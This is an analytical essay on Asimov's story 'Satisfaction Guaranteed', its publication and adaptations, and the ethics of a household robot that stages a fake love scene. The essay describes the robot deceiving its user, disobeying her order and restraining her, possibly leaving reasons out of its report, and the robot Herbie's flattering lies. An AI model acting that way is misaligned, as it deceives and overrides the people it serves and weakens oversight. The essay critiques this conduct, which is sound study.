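# Isaac Asimov's "Satisfaction Guaranteed": a household robot that deceives a woman to help her

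## The story and its publication

"Satisfaction Guaranteed" is a science fiction short story by the American writer Isaac Asimov, published in the April 1951 issue of *Amazing Stories*. It is part of his long series about robots. A manufacturer lends a humanoid household robot called Tony to a nervous housewife, Claire Belmont, for three weeks. Tony cleans and redecorates her house and gives her a new look. On the last evening, he takes her in his arms and talks like a lover, having opened the curtains so that her guests will see.

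Asimov's robots are engineered products with built-in safeguards. When he began writing about them, around 1940, a stock science fiction plot had a robot destroy its maker. In his 1964 collection *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov recalled deciding that no robot of his would "turn stupidly on his creator" just to show that knowledge is dangerous. He thought of a robot as one more tool. People expect a tool to be safe, do its job and not break in use, and Asimov later argued that his robots' rules only put those expectations into words.

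The rules are the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law is that "A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". The inaction clause turns a ban into a duty, since a robot that must not allow harm has to notice it and act to prevent it. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or the Second.

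Asimov first set out all three Laws of Robotics together in his 1942 story "Runaround". He credited them to his editor, John W. Campbell, and to a conversation they had in December 1940. Campbell said that Asimov already had the Laws in his head and only needed to state them. Asimov traced the inaction clause to "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough that mocks people who keep the commandment against killing but see no need to make any effort to keep others alive.

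### The terms of the trial

The robots in these stories come from a fictional company, the United States Robots and Mechanical Men Corporation, or U.S. Robots. "Satisfaction Guaranteed" takes place about fifty years after the Second World War. The company has so far made only industrial models, for deep mines, underwater work and other places where human labor is impractical. It now wants to put robots in cities and homes, so it needs ordinary people to accept them without fear. Tony, designated TN-3 by the factory, is the test case. He is tall, dark and handsome, with flexible plastic skin over a light alloy frame. His hands are warm, his voice is deep, and his expression never changes.

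Claire's husband, Larry, works for U.S. Robots and has already agreed to the trial. When the story opens, Claire is telling him that she can't have Tony in the house. Larry answers that they are committed. The company is sending him to Washington because of the arrangement, and a promotion will probably follow. He steers her with a hand on her back into the living room, where Tony is waiting with Susan Calvin, the company's senior psychologist. Asimov calls her a "robopsychologist", a scientist who studies how robots think. She appears throughout the robot stories as a cold, formidable woman who has spent her life among machines.

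Calvin explains to Claire that the factory fixes the connections in Tony's brain beforehand, so he arrives knowing English and whatever else his job requires. Calvin then recites the First Law, the most important connection. Claire quietly asks what will happen if she makes Tony angry. Calvin tells her that he can't get angry with her, and that nobody can force a robot to harm a human being.

The trial turns out not to be legal yet. Larry is going to Washington to arrange tests under government supervision, and in the meantime Tony will stay indoors and Claire must let nobody see him. Larry can't stay with her because U.S. Robots wants to test Tony under severe conditions, with someone who has no experience of robots, and Larry knows too much about them. When Claire asks what Tony does, Calvin answers that he does housework, then gets up to leave.

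All of this reassurance is about Tony's temper and strength. Neither Larry nor Calvin suggests that three weeks alone with a handsome, attentive machine might affect Claire in some other way.

### What happens in the house

Claire avoids Tony for the first day. On the second morning he brings her breakfast in bed. She then goes down to inspect the kitchen and finds it so clean that she doubts he has used it. He has also polished the living-room furniture overnight, in the dark, because he can see by ultraviolet light and doesn't sleep. She remarks sourly that his kind will put houseworkers out of a job. Tony replies that people have more important work to do, and praises the human brain, including hers. She tells him he can have hers. He says she must be unhappy to say such a thing, and asks whether he can do anything.

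Claire surprises herself by telling the robot that Larry thinks she has no brain. He is becoming important and wants a hostess who can bring him into society, like Gladys Claffern, the glamorous center of a local clique. Claire can make a house comfortable, but not stylish enough for magazines to photograph.

Tony asks for books on interior decoration. Claire brings two volumes home from the public library, and he reads them by flipping the pages. More books follow over the next several days, on color matching, cosmetics, carpentry, fashion and the history of costume. Within the week he has cut her hair, adjusted her eyebrows and changed the shade of her powder and lipstick, and it takes her quite a while to get used to her beautiful, unfamiliar reflection. She leaves all this out of her letters to Larry because she is looking forward to surprising him, and part of her knows that the surprise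 will also be a kind of revenge.

Tony turns to the house next. He can't go out, so he writes the lists and Claire does the shopping. When she worries about the cost, he sends her to Calvin with a note saying it is part of the experiment. Calvin asks a few questions and gives her an unlimited charge account at the company's expense.

At an expensive dress salon, a haughty salesman overrules everything Claire asks for until she telephones Tony, describes him as her secretary and hands over the receiver. After the call, the salesman is meek. Claire rings Tony back to thank him and calls him a dear, then turns round to find Gladys Claffern looking at her. Claire immediately loses her new confidence. Gladys calls Claire's hair quaint and asks whether her husband's name isn't Lawrence. Claire has to explain that Tony is a friend of her husband's who is helping her choose some things. Gladys therefore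 knows Tony's name and is suspicious about him well before she sees anything through a window.

Claire goes home and cries in front of Tony. She says she really hates herself, not Gladys, because Gladys is everything she would like to be, at least on the outside. They have ten days left, and Tony proposes inviting Gladys and her friends to a housewarming on his last evening. He predicts that they will come to laugh and won't be able to.

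Claire objects that the success would be his, not hers. Tony answers that nobody manages alone, and that Gladys herself depends on money and social position without questioning it. He adds that he has to obey people but can do so grudgingly or generously, and that he is generous with Claire because she is kind. As he lets go of her hands, his fingers press hers. In her thoughts, she corrects "his fingers" to "its fingers", then runs to the bathroom and scrubs her hands.

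From then on she watches him closely. Tony papers and paints through the nights. Claire tries to help only once, by hanging a picture, and the ladder slips from under her. Tony catches her before she hits the floor and asks if she is hurt. When she realizes that he is holding her, she screams and pushes him away. She spends the rest of the day in her room, and after that she sleeps with a chair against the bedroom door.

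On the last evening, as the clock strikes eight, Claire tells Tony to get down to the basement before the guests arrive. Instead, he puts his arms around her. He calls her Claire, though he has called her Mrs. Belmont for three weeks. He tells her that he is leaving the next day and doesn't want to, and that he has found more in himself than a desire to please her. His face is very close to hers when the doorbell rings. She struggles for a moment, and then he is gone. She then sees that the front curtains, which were closed fifteen minutes earlier, are open and that everybody outside must have been watching.

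The guests come in politely, and Gladys asks a pointed question about Larry. Claire no longer cares what they think. She laughs at them and says that she hasn't been lonely at all, while Gladys grows furious and wants to leave early. On the way out somebody whispers about how handsome Tony was, and Claire realizes that she has the upper hand because, although any of these women may be prettier or richer than she is, none of them could have such a lover. Then she remembers that he is a machine. She runs to her bed and weeps all night, and shortly before dawn a car takes him away.

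The final scene takes place at U.S. Robots, after Washington has agreed to the tests and Larry has been promoted to Associate Engineer. He stops at Calvin's office, where she is sitting with the mathematician Peter Bogert, and asks about the bills for the house, which the company has written off as part of the experiment. But he mainly wants to know what happened to his wife. He says she seems like another person, and not only in her looks. He isn't disappointed, but he finds the change a little frightening. Calvin tells him that Claire deserves the promotion more than he does. After he leaves, she explains to Bogert that the First Law drove Tony to stage the love scene. They agree that the company must rebuild the TN model, but for different reasons.

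### Three errors in common summaries

At the end of the story, Tony embraces Claire and declares his feelings for her, but Asimov describes no kiss. Tony's lips are almost on hers when the bell rings, and he then disappears. The women outside may well believe they saw a kiss, which would suit Tony's plan just as well. Short summaries often get this wrong, and a common version has Tony kissing Claire in full view of the neighbors.

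In the last conversation, Calvin says explicitly that the company will rebuild the TN model entirely, but she disagrees with Bogert's reason. He objects to a robot that makes love to its owner, while she is concerned about what the owner may come to feel. Some accounts wrongly have her opposing the redesign, probably because she calls Tony clever and tells Bogert that he is blind.

The story doesn't confirm the claim that Claire ends up depressed once Tony has gone. Asimov gives her one terrible night, which Bogert, going by Tony's report, calls hysterics. She never appears again, and the only later witness to her state of mind is Larry, who finds her changed and on the whole likes the change. Larry isn't an observant husband, and Claire has kept things from him before, so a reader may suspect that she is grieving where he can't see it. This matters for judging Tony, because his plan has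 failed if Claire sinks into a lasting depression. As Asimov wrote it, the plan seems to have worked, though it caused her at least one night's misery and a good deal of fear beforehand.

### Publication

*Amazing Stories*, which Hugo Gernsback launched in 1926, was the first magazine devoted solely to science fiction. Its reputation was poor by the time it published Asimov's story. In the 1940s its editor, Raymond Palmer, had raised circulation with a series of stories, presented as fact, that blamed accidents and disasters on malevolent robots called "deros". His successor, Howard Browne, planned to relaunch the magazine in April 1951, its twenty-fifth anniversary, with better paper and better-known writers. Asimov was among the authors who promised him new work. The Korean War brought budget cuts, and the publisher, Ziff-Davis, dropped the plan. "Satisfaction Guaranteed" came out that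 April in the ordinary pulp edition and may have been one of the stories Browne had lined up.

Asimov reprinted "Satisfaction Guaranteed" in three collections. Reviewers had teased him for setting his stories all over the Galaxy, so for *Earth Is Room Enough* (1957) he chose stories that take place on Earth. Of the fifteen, only this one belongs to the robot series. In *The Rest of the Robots* he grouped it with three others under the heading "Susan Calvin". In his introduction to them, he confesses that he had fallen in love with Calvin, notes that she has only a small part in this story, and mentions the unusual amount of mail it brought him. It also appears with the Calvin stories in *The Complete Robot* (1982), a collection of 31 of his robot stories, between "Liar!" and "Lenny".

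### Adaptations

The BBC adapted the story for *Out of the Unknown*, a science fiction anthology series that ran on BBC2 from 1965 to 1971. The episode aired on 29 December 1966. Hugh Leonard wrote the script, John Gorrie directed, and Wendy Craig played Claire. According to *Out of the Unknown*, a set of online episode reviews named after the series, Asimov was the show's most adapted author, with six episodes, of which only the first two survive.

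The episode is lost because the BBC destroyed many of the series' prints and tapes. Rose's *Missing Episodes Clips Guide* lists what remains: three linked sound extracts, in which a highly suspicious Claire talks with Tony just after Larry has left, and a film clip in which her husband introduces her to the robot. Rose puts the clip at just over a minute, but the surviving footage runs nearly two and a half minutes.

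Leonard seems to have changed the setting. In Rose's description, Larry leaves the prototype with Claire as an unofficial field experiment and goes to America to discuss a financial deal for producing the robots, so the Belmonts presumably live somewhere else. In Asimov's story, Larry goes only to Washington, on legal business.

Fragments like these survived largely by luck. According to Cutler's *Out of the Unknown Clips Guide* (2017), the 1960s BBC documentary series *Towards Tomorrow* reused clips from the drama in two programs about Asimov's work. Many of the sound extracts exist because a viewer, Trevor Wells, taped short passages off the air at home; he found tape too expensive to use for whole plays. A documentary on the British Film Institute's 2014 DVD release of *Out of the Unknown* includes the restored film footage. The BBC's written records hold scripts for all the missing episodes,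 as Rose notes, so Leonard's version of the last evening still exists on paper.

BBC Radio 4 broadcast a new adaptation in 2002, in its Afternoon Play slot.

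## Why the First Law leads Tony to deceive Claire

In the text that Asimov reprinted in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), only Susan Calvin explains Tony's behavior, in a few sentences to Bogert. She says that Tony had to obey the First Law, and that Claire's sense of inadequacy was harming her. According to Calvin, he courted Claire because any woman would appreciate the compliment of stirring passion in a cold machine, and he deliberately opened the curtains so that the other women would see and envy her.

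Claire's low opinion of herself counts as harm under the First Law, and the inaction clause obliges Tony to relieve it even though he didn't cause it. This duty outranks orders, which fall under the Second Law. Claire measures herself against Gladys Claffern, so the remedy is to make Gladys envy her.

The ranking of the Laws matters on the last evening, when Claire orders Tony to go to the basement. The Second Law alone would make him obey, but he takes hold of her instead. He also breaks Larry's rule that nobody may see him, though he has obeyed Larry's other instruction, never to leave the house. None of the Three Laws mentions lying or telling the truth.

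The Laws don't say that hurt feelings are harm, but it is natural to interpret them that way. Clarke pointed out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) that a robot that is aware of human feelings has to weigh psychological injury as well as physical injury. But the inaction clause then has hardly any limit, since nearly everybody is unhappy about something. Clarke cites a cynical rewording of the First Law by the main human character of Asimov's robot novels, under which a robot may hurt people if it can find a way to prove that this is for their ultimate good.

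### What Calvin leaves out

Calvin says very little about how Claire felt. Claire screamed when Tony caught her, and she put a chair against her bedroom door. Tony was trying to spare her distress, and he had good evidence that his touch frightened her. She struggled on the last evening too, and afterwards she wept all night. Tony evidently knew about the screaming and the sleepless night, because Bogert cites Tony's own report when he mentions them. Asimov doesn't explain why the First Law clause that forced Tony to embrace her at eight o'clock didn't also force him to comfort her that night. Perhaps Tony judged that comforting her would make things worse.

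Tony also never asked Claire before staging the scene at the window. Earlier in the trial, he had asked whether she wanted a house like the ones in magazines before he offered to help, and he had argued for the housewarming but left her to send the invitations. He could likewise have explained the trick with the curtains and invited her to stand at the window with him. That would have been enough for the guests, but Claire would not have found a declaration of love very flattering if she had helped to plan it.

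Claire may not have needed the declaration. Shortly before eight she tries a look of contemptuous amusement in the mirror, and it works. She feels that her new clothes bring pride and confidence. Tony might reply that she had felt confident in the dress salon too, until Gladys looked at her, but he doesn't wait to see how she would manage.

If hurt feelings are harm, envy presumably is too, and Tony set out to make Gladys envious. The First Law protects every human being, and Clarke quotes another Asimov story in which a robot may not harm anyone, "variety skunk or variety angel". Calvin doesn't mention the harm to Gladys. Tony may have weighed her one evening of jealousy against years of misery for Claire. Asimov's robots do sometimes weigh harm to one person against harm to another, though Clarke finds the stories inconsistent about this.

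Clarke reports two rules of thumb from Asimov's later novels that would have made Tony's decision harder. Harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction, and a robot should prefer truth to untruth when the harms are roughly equal. To justify Tony's deception under those rules, Claire's sense of inadequacy would have to be clearly worse than the fright and the lie together, a comparison Calvin doesn't make in the 1951 story.

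### The risk to the marriage

Calvin also says that the plan carried no possible risk to Claire's marriage, presumably because Larry knows what Tony is and can't be jealous of a machine. As she faces down her guests, Claire also thinks that Larry will know the truth if the story ever reaches him.

The truth would undo Tony's help, because Claire has an advantage over the guests only while they believe that Tony is a man. Gladys has believed since the encounter at the dress salon that he is a friend of Larry's. If the gossip spreads, Larry can either let people think that his wife was unfaithful or tell them that she was in the arms of a household machine, which Gladys would enjoy even more. On the night of the party, he isn't free to tell them about the robot because the trial isn't legal yet.

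Calvin ignores a further problem. Larry hopes to have a TN model by the following year, and other households will presumably get them too. If the finished model looks like Tony, Claire's guests will sooner or later see one and realize that the man they took for her lover was a robot. Calvin's decision to rebuild the model may prevent this, but Tony couldn't have counted on it.

So Calvin is right that Tony was never going to run off with Claire, but she is wrong to call the plan free of risk, because a husband who cares as much about his place in society as Larry does could lose a lot from a rumor like this one.

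### Whether Tony meant what he said

All of this assumes that Calvin is right about Tony's motive. Asimov gives readers Tony's words and actions and Calvin's opinion of them, but not Tony's thoughts or his report. Summaries tend to add the missing reasoning. Fandom's *Satisfaction Guaranteed*, an entry in a fan encyclopedia, describes Tony analyzing Claire's emotional state and then setting out to improve her life, as if Asimov had written this into the story.

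The best evidence that Tony was pretending is that he opened the curtains and took hold of Claire just as the guests were due, which suggests he wanted them to see. His design also points to pretense. He has told Claire that he cannot hate, and Calvin has said that the factory made him unable to get angry with her. It would be odd if the engineers had left out anger and put in love by accident, although accidents do happen at U.S. Robots, as "Liar!" will show.

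The guests were outside the house, where they could see Tony but almost certainly couldn't hear him, so the embrace was enough for them. Yet he also told Claire that there was "more in me than just a desire to please you", which is one reason to take him at his word. Calvin can answer that these words were the compliment, and that Tony intended them for Claire alone.

That answer is harder to apply to the conversation ten days earlier, when Tony told Claire that he wouldn't obey Gladys as generously as he obeyed her, and then pressed her fingers. Nobody was watching, and he already seemed to prefer Claire to Gladys. A defender of Calvin could say that Tony was already helping Claire in the same way, only more mildly. That's possible, but a theory stretched this far could explain almost anything Tony does.

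Calvin's authority has limits too. She admits to Bogert that she overlooked something important about the experiment. She also seems to be inferring Tony's reasons. Bogert has read Tony's report thoroughly and still doesn't see why Tony acted as he did, which suggests that Tony described what happened without giving his reasons.

Pretense is still the likelier reading, mainly because of the curtains. But Tony could have staged the scene for Claire's benefit and also meant what he said. Bogert thinks it doesn't matter whether Tony meant it, since the effect on her was horrifying either way. He may be right as far as the company is concerned, but the answer does affect what kind of wrong, if any, Tony did her.

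### Manipulation and paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophers' accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give an influential account of the first type in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. In their view, manipulators typically exploit a vulnerability, and the more closely they tailor their methods to one person, the more we should worry.

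Claire notices that Tony is holding her but doesn't know why. She sees that the curtains are open, but Asimov never shows her working out that Tony opened them to help her. Susser and colleagues allow for this case because they also count influence as hidden when it undermines assumptions that people can normally rely on. Claire could reasonably assume that a household robot would go to the basement when she told him to, and that a declaration of feeling wasn't a form of treatment. The vulnerability is her sense of inferiority to Gladys, which she confided to Tony in tears, and he designed the scene for her alone.

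On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. If Tony was pretending, he gave Claire the false impression that she had moved him. If he meant it, he tricked her only about having staged the scene. Anne Barnhill's version of this account might clear him of manipulation. She adds that the faulty state is typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in the target's interest, and Tony could argue that a flattering illusion was very much in Claire's interest.

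Pressure fits the scene worst. In the literature on manipulation, it means tactics such as nagging and emotional blackmail, which make it unpleasant to refuse the manipulator. Tony doesn't ask Claire for anything she could refuse, and holding on to her while she struggles is force rather than pressure.

Tony can also be accused of paternalism. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a definition with three conditions: one person limits another's liberty or interferes with her decisions, does so against her will or without her consent, and does it for her own good. Tony meets the first two whatever he felt, because he restrained Claire and decided for her what her neighbors would believe about her private life. The third depends on whether Calvin's explanation is right. If he was acting on a desire of his own, the embrace was an unwelcome advance rather than paternalism.

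If Calvin is right, Tony is therefore guilty of benevolent manipulation, which means secretly influencing a person's feelings or choices for her own good and without her consent. The alternative reading reflects almost as badly on him.

### Whom Tony deceives, and about what

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, give signs of an inner state or ability that it lacks, or conceal one that it has. Danaher considers the third kind the most serious and compares it to betrayal.

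The guests leave with a false belief about the world, that Claire has a lover, but they are also wrong about Tony himself, whom they take for a man. If Calvin is right, Tony's declaration to Claire signals an inner state that he lacks.

Concealment is harder to establish. Tony may have had feelings for Claire and hidden them from the company by leaving them out of his report, but without the report this is a guess. What he says to Claire is better evidence. As he embraces her, he tells her that there are many things he isn't made to understand and that this must be one of them. On Calvin's reading, he has already worked out what Claire thinks of herself, what Gladys will think of Claire and what people can see from the front step, so he is claiming not to understand a situation he is managing. Calvin calls him clever and doesn't seem to object.

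### Whether a good motive excuses him

If manipulation were wrong only because it harms its target, manipulating people for their own good would never be even slightly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people find this implausible. In an example from Susser and colleagues, you plan an evening of drinking, though you agree you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. You have made the choice you thought better, but you would still feel manipulated if you found out why the articles were there.

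A common position is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a man manipulates a woman to stop her from going back to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, all things considered, but it would still have been better to find another way. Claire's situation was less urgent, and Tony had the obvious alternative of asking her.

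Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, is more relaxed about manipulation. He counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a social occasion go better as manipulation, but he denies that manipulation is typically bad. His example seems to fit Claire's housewarming. But Cohen also thinks manipulation comes in degrees, and that a case is clearer when it involves features such as playing on psychological vulnerabilities, hiding what one is doing, having unwanted effects on the target and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Tony's embrace has all of these, which makes it a much clearer case than telling a nervous hostess that she looks lovely.

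Some roboticists have defended this kind of deception. Ronald Arkin, who has worked on robot deception for years, argues that it can benefit the person deceived, for example when a rescue robot calms a panicking victim. Calvin makes the same kind of argument for Tony. But a rescue robot may have only minutes and no other way to help, while Tony had ten days between proposing the party and holding it.

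Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey object to judging such cases by the deceiver's motive. In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), they argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. They are especially concerned about robots that look and behave as if they think or feel, because people may trust them too much or rely on them for care and companionship.

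By this standard, nobody has to settle what was going on inside Tony. Claire's fear and her night of weeping count against him even if he meant well, and her new confidence counts in his favor. Bogert says much the same in 1951 when he asks what difference it makes whether Tony was pretending. The Sharkeys' approach seems more useful for a manufacturer, which can observe a customer's distress more easily than a robot's sincerity. But it leaves out that Claire could still complain that Tony had used her feelings without asking, even if she had never felt worse for it.

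### Herbie's lies and why they fail

Asimov had already written about a robot that lies to spare people's feelings. In "Liar!", a 1941 story collected in *I, Robot*, U.S. Robots accidentally produces a robot that can read minds, RB-34, whom the staff call Herbie. Calvin, who is thirty-eight, is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too. When she asks about a pretty visitor Ashe had shown round the plant, Herbie says the woman is only Ashe's cousin, and Calvin starts wearing make-up.

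Herbie also tells the others what they want to hear. Bogert, who is in this story too, hopes to replace the elderly director, Alfred Lanning, so Herbie tells him that Lanning has already resigned and that Bogert is next in line. When the two men argue about a piece of mathematics, Herbie tells Bogert that he sees no mistake in Bogert's work, then produces a solution that agrees with Lanning's.

Herbie's lies come out within days. Ashe tells Calvin that he is marrying the visitor. She runs to Herbie, who tries to persuade her that she is dreaming. Meanwhile, Bogert boasts to Lanning about the resignation, and the two of them go to Herbie for an explanation. He can't answer, because either answer would hurt one of them. Calvin then realizes that Herbie lied because the First Law forbids harm of any kind, and a robot that reads minds knows that deflated egos and ruined hopes hurt.

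Calvin takes her revenge with the same logic. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong when the company built Herbie, but learning it from a machine would humiliate them. Herbie will therefore hurt them whether he answers or keeps quiet. Calvin repeats this to him until he screams and collapses for good.

"Satisfaction Guaranteed" shares an idea with Asimov's story about Herbie, a robot who tells Calvin that somebody loves her. But Calvin can't be remembering Herbie when she explains Tony to Bogert, because the dates conflict. In *I, Robot* she is born in 1982 and meets Herbie in 2021, while "Satisfaction Guaranteed" takes place in the 1990s, when she would be a child. Asimov clearly didn't worry about this.

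Tony does better than Herbie partly because his lies are harder to check. Herbie lies about the engagements and resignations of people who work nearby and can simply be asked. Claire cannot test what Tony tells her about himself. The guests could expose him only by discovering that he is a robot, and he is gone by the next morning.

Herbie also promises different things to people who talk to one another, and Lanning and Bogert can't both be right. Tony tries to help only one person. He causes Gladys some pain, but he doesn't have to face her afterwards, and he can't read her mind.

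The most important difference is that Tony's lie changes Claire's situation, whereas Herbie only tells people that things are already as they would like them to be. Ashe is no more in love with Calvin after Herbie says he is. Claire's guests are mistaken about who Tony is, but they really do envy her, and she sees it in their faces. She can keep relying on that envy for as long as the secret holds.

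Tony also never faces the kind of question that destroyed Herbie, because the car comes for him before dawn. Claire might otherwise have asked whether he had meant the compliment. Answering yes could have deepened her unhappiness about losing him, and answering no would have taken the compliment back.

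## Claire's attachment and the decision to rebuild the robot

Larry and Calvin tell Claire at the start that Tony is a robot, and Tony himself describes his plastic skin and metal frame to her, so nobody deceives her about what he is. But she keeps forgetting, and she gets more upset each time she remembers.

### How the attachment forms

Claire is afraid of Tony at first. When Larry pushes her into the living room, the narration follows her gaze, and one sentence refers to Tony as "it" and then to Claire as "his hostess-to-be". She wonders whether his hair has separate strands and whether the olive skin continues under his clothes. A few minutes later she catches his eye and almost smiles at him before she remembers that he is a robot.

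The robot's resemblance to a man makes Claire's fear worse. On the second morning, after he offers to help her dress, she thinks he would be less frightening if he looked more like a machine. Soon afterwards, in the kitchen, she seems to want the opposite, thinking she could have warmed to him if the corner of his mouth had moved even slightly.

That morning Claire tells him about Larry, but she won't cry in front of the robot because she feels she must uphold the honor of the human race. About ten days into the trial, after Gladys humiliates her in the dress salon, she weeps and rages freely in front of him.

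While Tony is reading the first library books, Claire picks up his hand to look at it, admires the fingernails, and then apologizes for prying into his insides when he doesn't ask about hers. Tony answers that his brain has no paths for that sort of curiosity. She feels something tighten inside her. She asks herself why she keeps forgetting, and whether she is so starved for sympathy that she would accept a robot as an equal because he sympathized. Claire explains her attachment here better than anyone else in the story does, and within days of meeting Tony.

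Claire finds it harder and harder to think of Tony as a machine. That night, her last thought before sleep is that his hand was warm and soft, which she credits to the factory. Later, when his fingers press hers, she can't put it down to good manufacturing. She has to force herself to think "its fingers", and Asimov writes that she scrubs her hands uselessly. When Tony catches her as she falls from the ladder, she notices before she screams that his hair does have separate strands, something she had wondered about on the first day.

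Just before eight on the last evening, Claire wonders what Larry will say about the house and realizes she doesn't care. She feels that the exciting days will end when Tony leaves rather than begin when Larry returns. She finds this strange and tries to recover her mood of three weeks earlier, but can't. This happens before Tony embraces her, so his declaration can't have created her attachment, though it probably made her last night worse.

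Claire never says she loves Tony, though Calvin thinks she does, and a reference entry, *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov* (Blaha, 2019), states that a woman falls in love with a humanoid robot. Claire calls Tony a dear on the telephone, and at the end of the party she exults that no other woman there could have so handsome a lover, but it is the guests who take him for her lover. A moment later her skin is crawling and she is shouting at an empty room to leave her alone, which sounds more like horror than longing.

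Attachment is a safer word. It means a lasting emotional bond to a machine, even if the person knows it is a machine. The only doubt is whether Claire's bond lasted, since Asimov doesn't follow her past that night. Her horror isn't evidence against attachment, since she may well be horrified because she is attached.

### What Bogert and Calvin would change

Bogert objects that the company can't have a robot that "makes love to his mistress", using the phrase in its older sense of courting. He points out that Claire avoided Tony, screamed when he held her and spent the last night in hysterics. Bogert is right about the avoidance, since Claire kept away from Tony on the first day and shut herself in her room after the fall from the ladder. But he leaves out that in between she took Tony's hands and cried in front of him, which Tony could have reported.

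If Bogert is right, the company has to change Tony's conduct but could keep his face, voice and warm hands. The new model must not embrace its owner or declare its feelings, whether or not it has any. This would be hard to achieve if Calvin is right that the First Law drove Tony to do these things, because the company can hardly weaken the law that makes its robots safe to sell. The engineers would have to stop the robot from treating a customer's insecurity as an emergency, or teach it to count such an embrace or declaration as a harm in itself.

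Calvin tells Bogert that a machine can't fall in love but a woman can, "even when it's hopeless and horrifying". Even if Tony had gone to the basement at eight o'clock, Claire would have felt that the exciting days were leaving with him. So Calvin has to change whatever made Claire grow fond of Tony. She says that the company will rebuild the model entirely, but Asimov never describes the new design. She might begin with the handsome face and the deep voice. A robot that looked like a machine would also have frightened Claire less on the second morning.

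That might not be enough, to judge by "Robbie", the first of the robot stories. Robbie is a metal nursemaid who can't speak. *The Next Seventy Thousand Years of Society*, a fan's synopsis of the series (Graehugel, 1966), recounts how the parents of eight-year-old Gloria sell him and give her a collie instead, and months later she is still moping. She insists that he was "a person just like you and me". Gloria is a child, and children get attached to much simpler things than robots. Still, Robbie didn't need a handsome face or a voice to win her affection, because he always had time for her.

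Claire was responding to Tony's attentiveness when she wondered whether she was starved for sympathy. If that attentiveness caused her attachment, Calvin would have to make the new model less attentive. But a robot that noticed Claire's unhappiness and did nothing would break the First Law as Calvin understands it. Calvin may be unable to solve this problem and still give U.S. Robots a household robot worth buying.

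Neither of them suggests warning customers or discusses what should happen in the Belmonts' own house. Larry expects to have a TN model there within a year, so Claire would be living with a rebuilt version of Tony. He mentions this plan to Calvin just before he asks about his wife, and Calvin doesn't comment on it.

### Calvin's shortcoming

Calvin finds it strange that she overlooked the danger and says this may reflect "a shortcoming in myself". The obvious interpretation is that she is too cold to think of love. Asimov introduces her in this story as a woman who has worked with machines so long that some of the steel has entered her blood. In *I Ought to be Thy Adam*, a thesis on *I, Robot*, Googe (2017) finds that Calvin shows less warmth and kindness than most of the robots she studies.

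But Calvin is capable of love. In the earlier story "Liar!", she falls for a colleague and believes a robot's lie that he loves her. She knows what hopeless love is like, and perhaps she overlooks it in Claire because she prefers not to think about it.

Calvin's fondness for robots suggests another explanation. Googe notes that her voice warms when she mentions them and that she calls them "essentially decent". Even after Herbie has humiliated her, she tells her colleagues that nothing is wrong with him, "only with us". Someone who thinks this way will check that the robot can't hurt anyone and assume the job is done, as Calvin did in Claire's living room. She blames people again at the end. By her account, Tony worked properly and the trouble came from what women are like, but this time she agrees to change the machine.

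Susan Calvin's partiality to robots seems a better explanation than her heartbreak over Milton Ashe, because it fits what she said to Claire. The heartbreak would make her more sympathetic, but this story doesn't mention it.

### The trial as an experiment on a person

Calvin calls the trial an experiment, and Claire is its subject as much as Tony is. Larry agreed to it before she did, and with his promotion at stake he won't let her back out. She learns that the trial is illegal only because she notices something Calvin says, and nobody tells her how to end it early.

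The company chose Claire because she knew nothing about robots. This makes some sense if it wanted to learn whether a frightened person can get used to one, since an engineer like Larry wouldn't be frightened. But it also meant that she had to rely on the company to tell her what might go wrong, and it told her only about dangers it believed it had already removed.

The secrecy made Claire more dependent on Tony. She couldn't let anybody see him, and Larry was away, so for three weeks Tony was the only one in the house she could talk to. He was also collecting information about her for a report to his manufacturer, including the fact that she didn't sleep on the last night. Neither Larry nor Calvin mentions a report when they introduce him, and Asimov never shows Claire learning of it.

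Calvin had one good chance to notice what was happening, when Claire came to U.S. Robots to ask for money. Claire looked different, wore a new hat, and was no longer afraid of her, so Calvin could easily have concluded that the trial was going well, as in some ways it was.

In the company's defense, Tony never injured Claire, and Calvin couldn't warn her about a risk she hadn't thought of. That defense no longer holds once Calvin understands what happened. She tells Larry not to worry, says that his wife handled herself very well, and adds that she never expected such a thorough test. The company now knows exactly what to correct, thanks to Claire. Calvin explains Tony's behavior only to Bogert, after Larry has gone. The company learns from Claire's distress, but as far as the story shows, nobody explains Tony's behavior to her, and she receives only a compliment through her husband.

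### The readers' letters

In 1964, Asimov recalled that almost all the letters about this story came from young women, and that almost all of them wrote wistfully of Tony, as if Asimov might know where to find him. He declined to draw any morals from this.

This is an anecdote. Asimov gives no count of the letters and quotes none of them, he was writing thirteen years after the story came out, and he was plainly enjoying the joke. People who write to an author about a character also tend to be the ones who liked that character. If he remembered correctly, though, some readers found Tony appealing despite Claire's terror, and longed for him even though he was a machine and fictional.

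### The story's view of women

The letters seem to support Calvin's claim that women can fall in love with machines. But she has studied only one woman, for three weeks and mostly through a robot's report. By saying "women" rather than "people", she also makes attachment look like a female weakness.

Men in other science fiction of the period have the same weakness. In Lester del Rey's 1938 story "Helen O'Loy", discussed in the online magazine Strange Horizons, an old man remembers a female robot as "a dream in spun plastics and metals". *That Does Not Compute* (DeSure, 2017), a thesis on female robots, describes a closer parallel, "The Lonely", an early episode of the television series *The Twilight Zone*. A convict named Corry is serving his sentence alone on an asteroid when a kindly warden gives him Alicia, a robot who looks exactly like a woman. She repels him at first. Then she cries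 and tells him that she can feel loneliness too, and in time he loves her so much that he refuses to go home without her.

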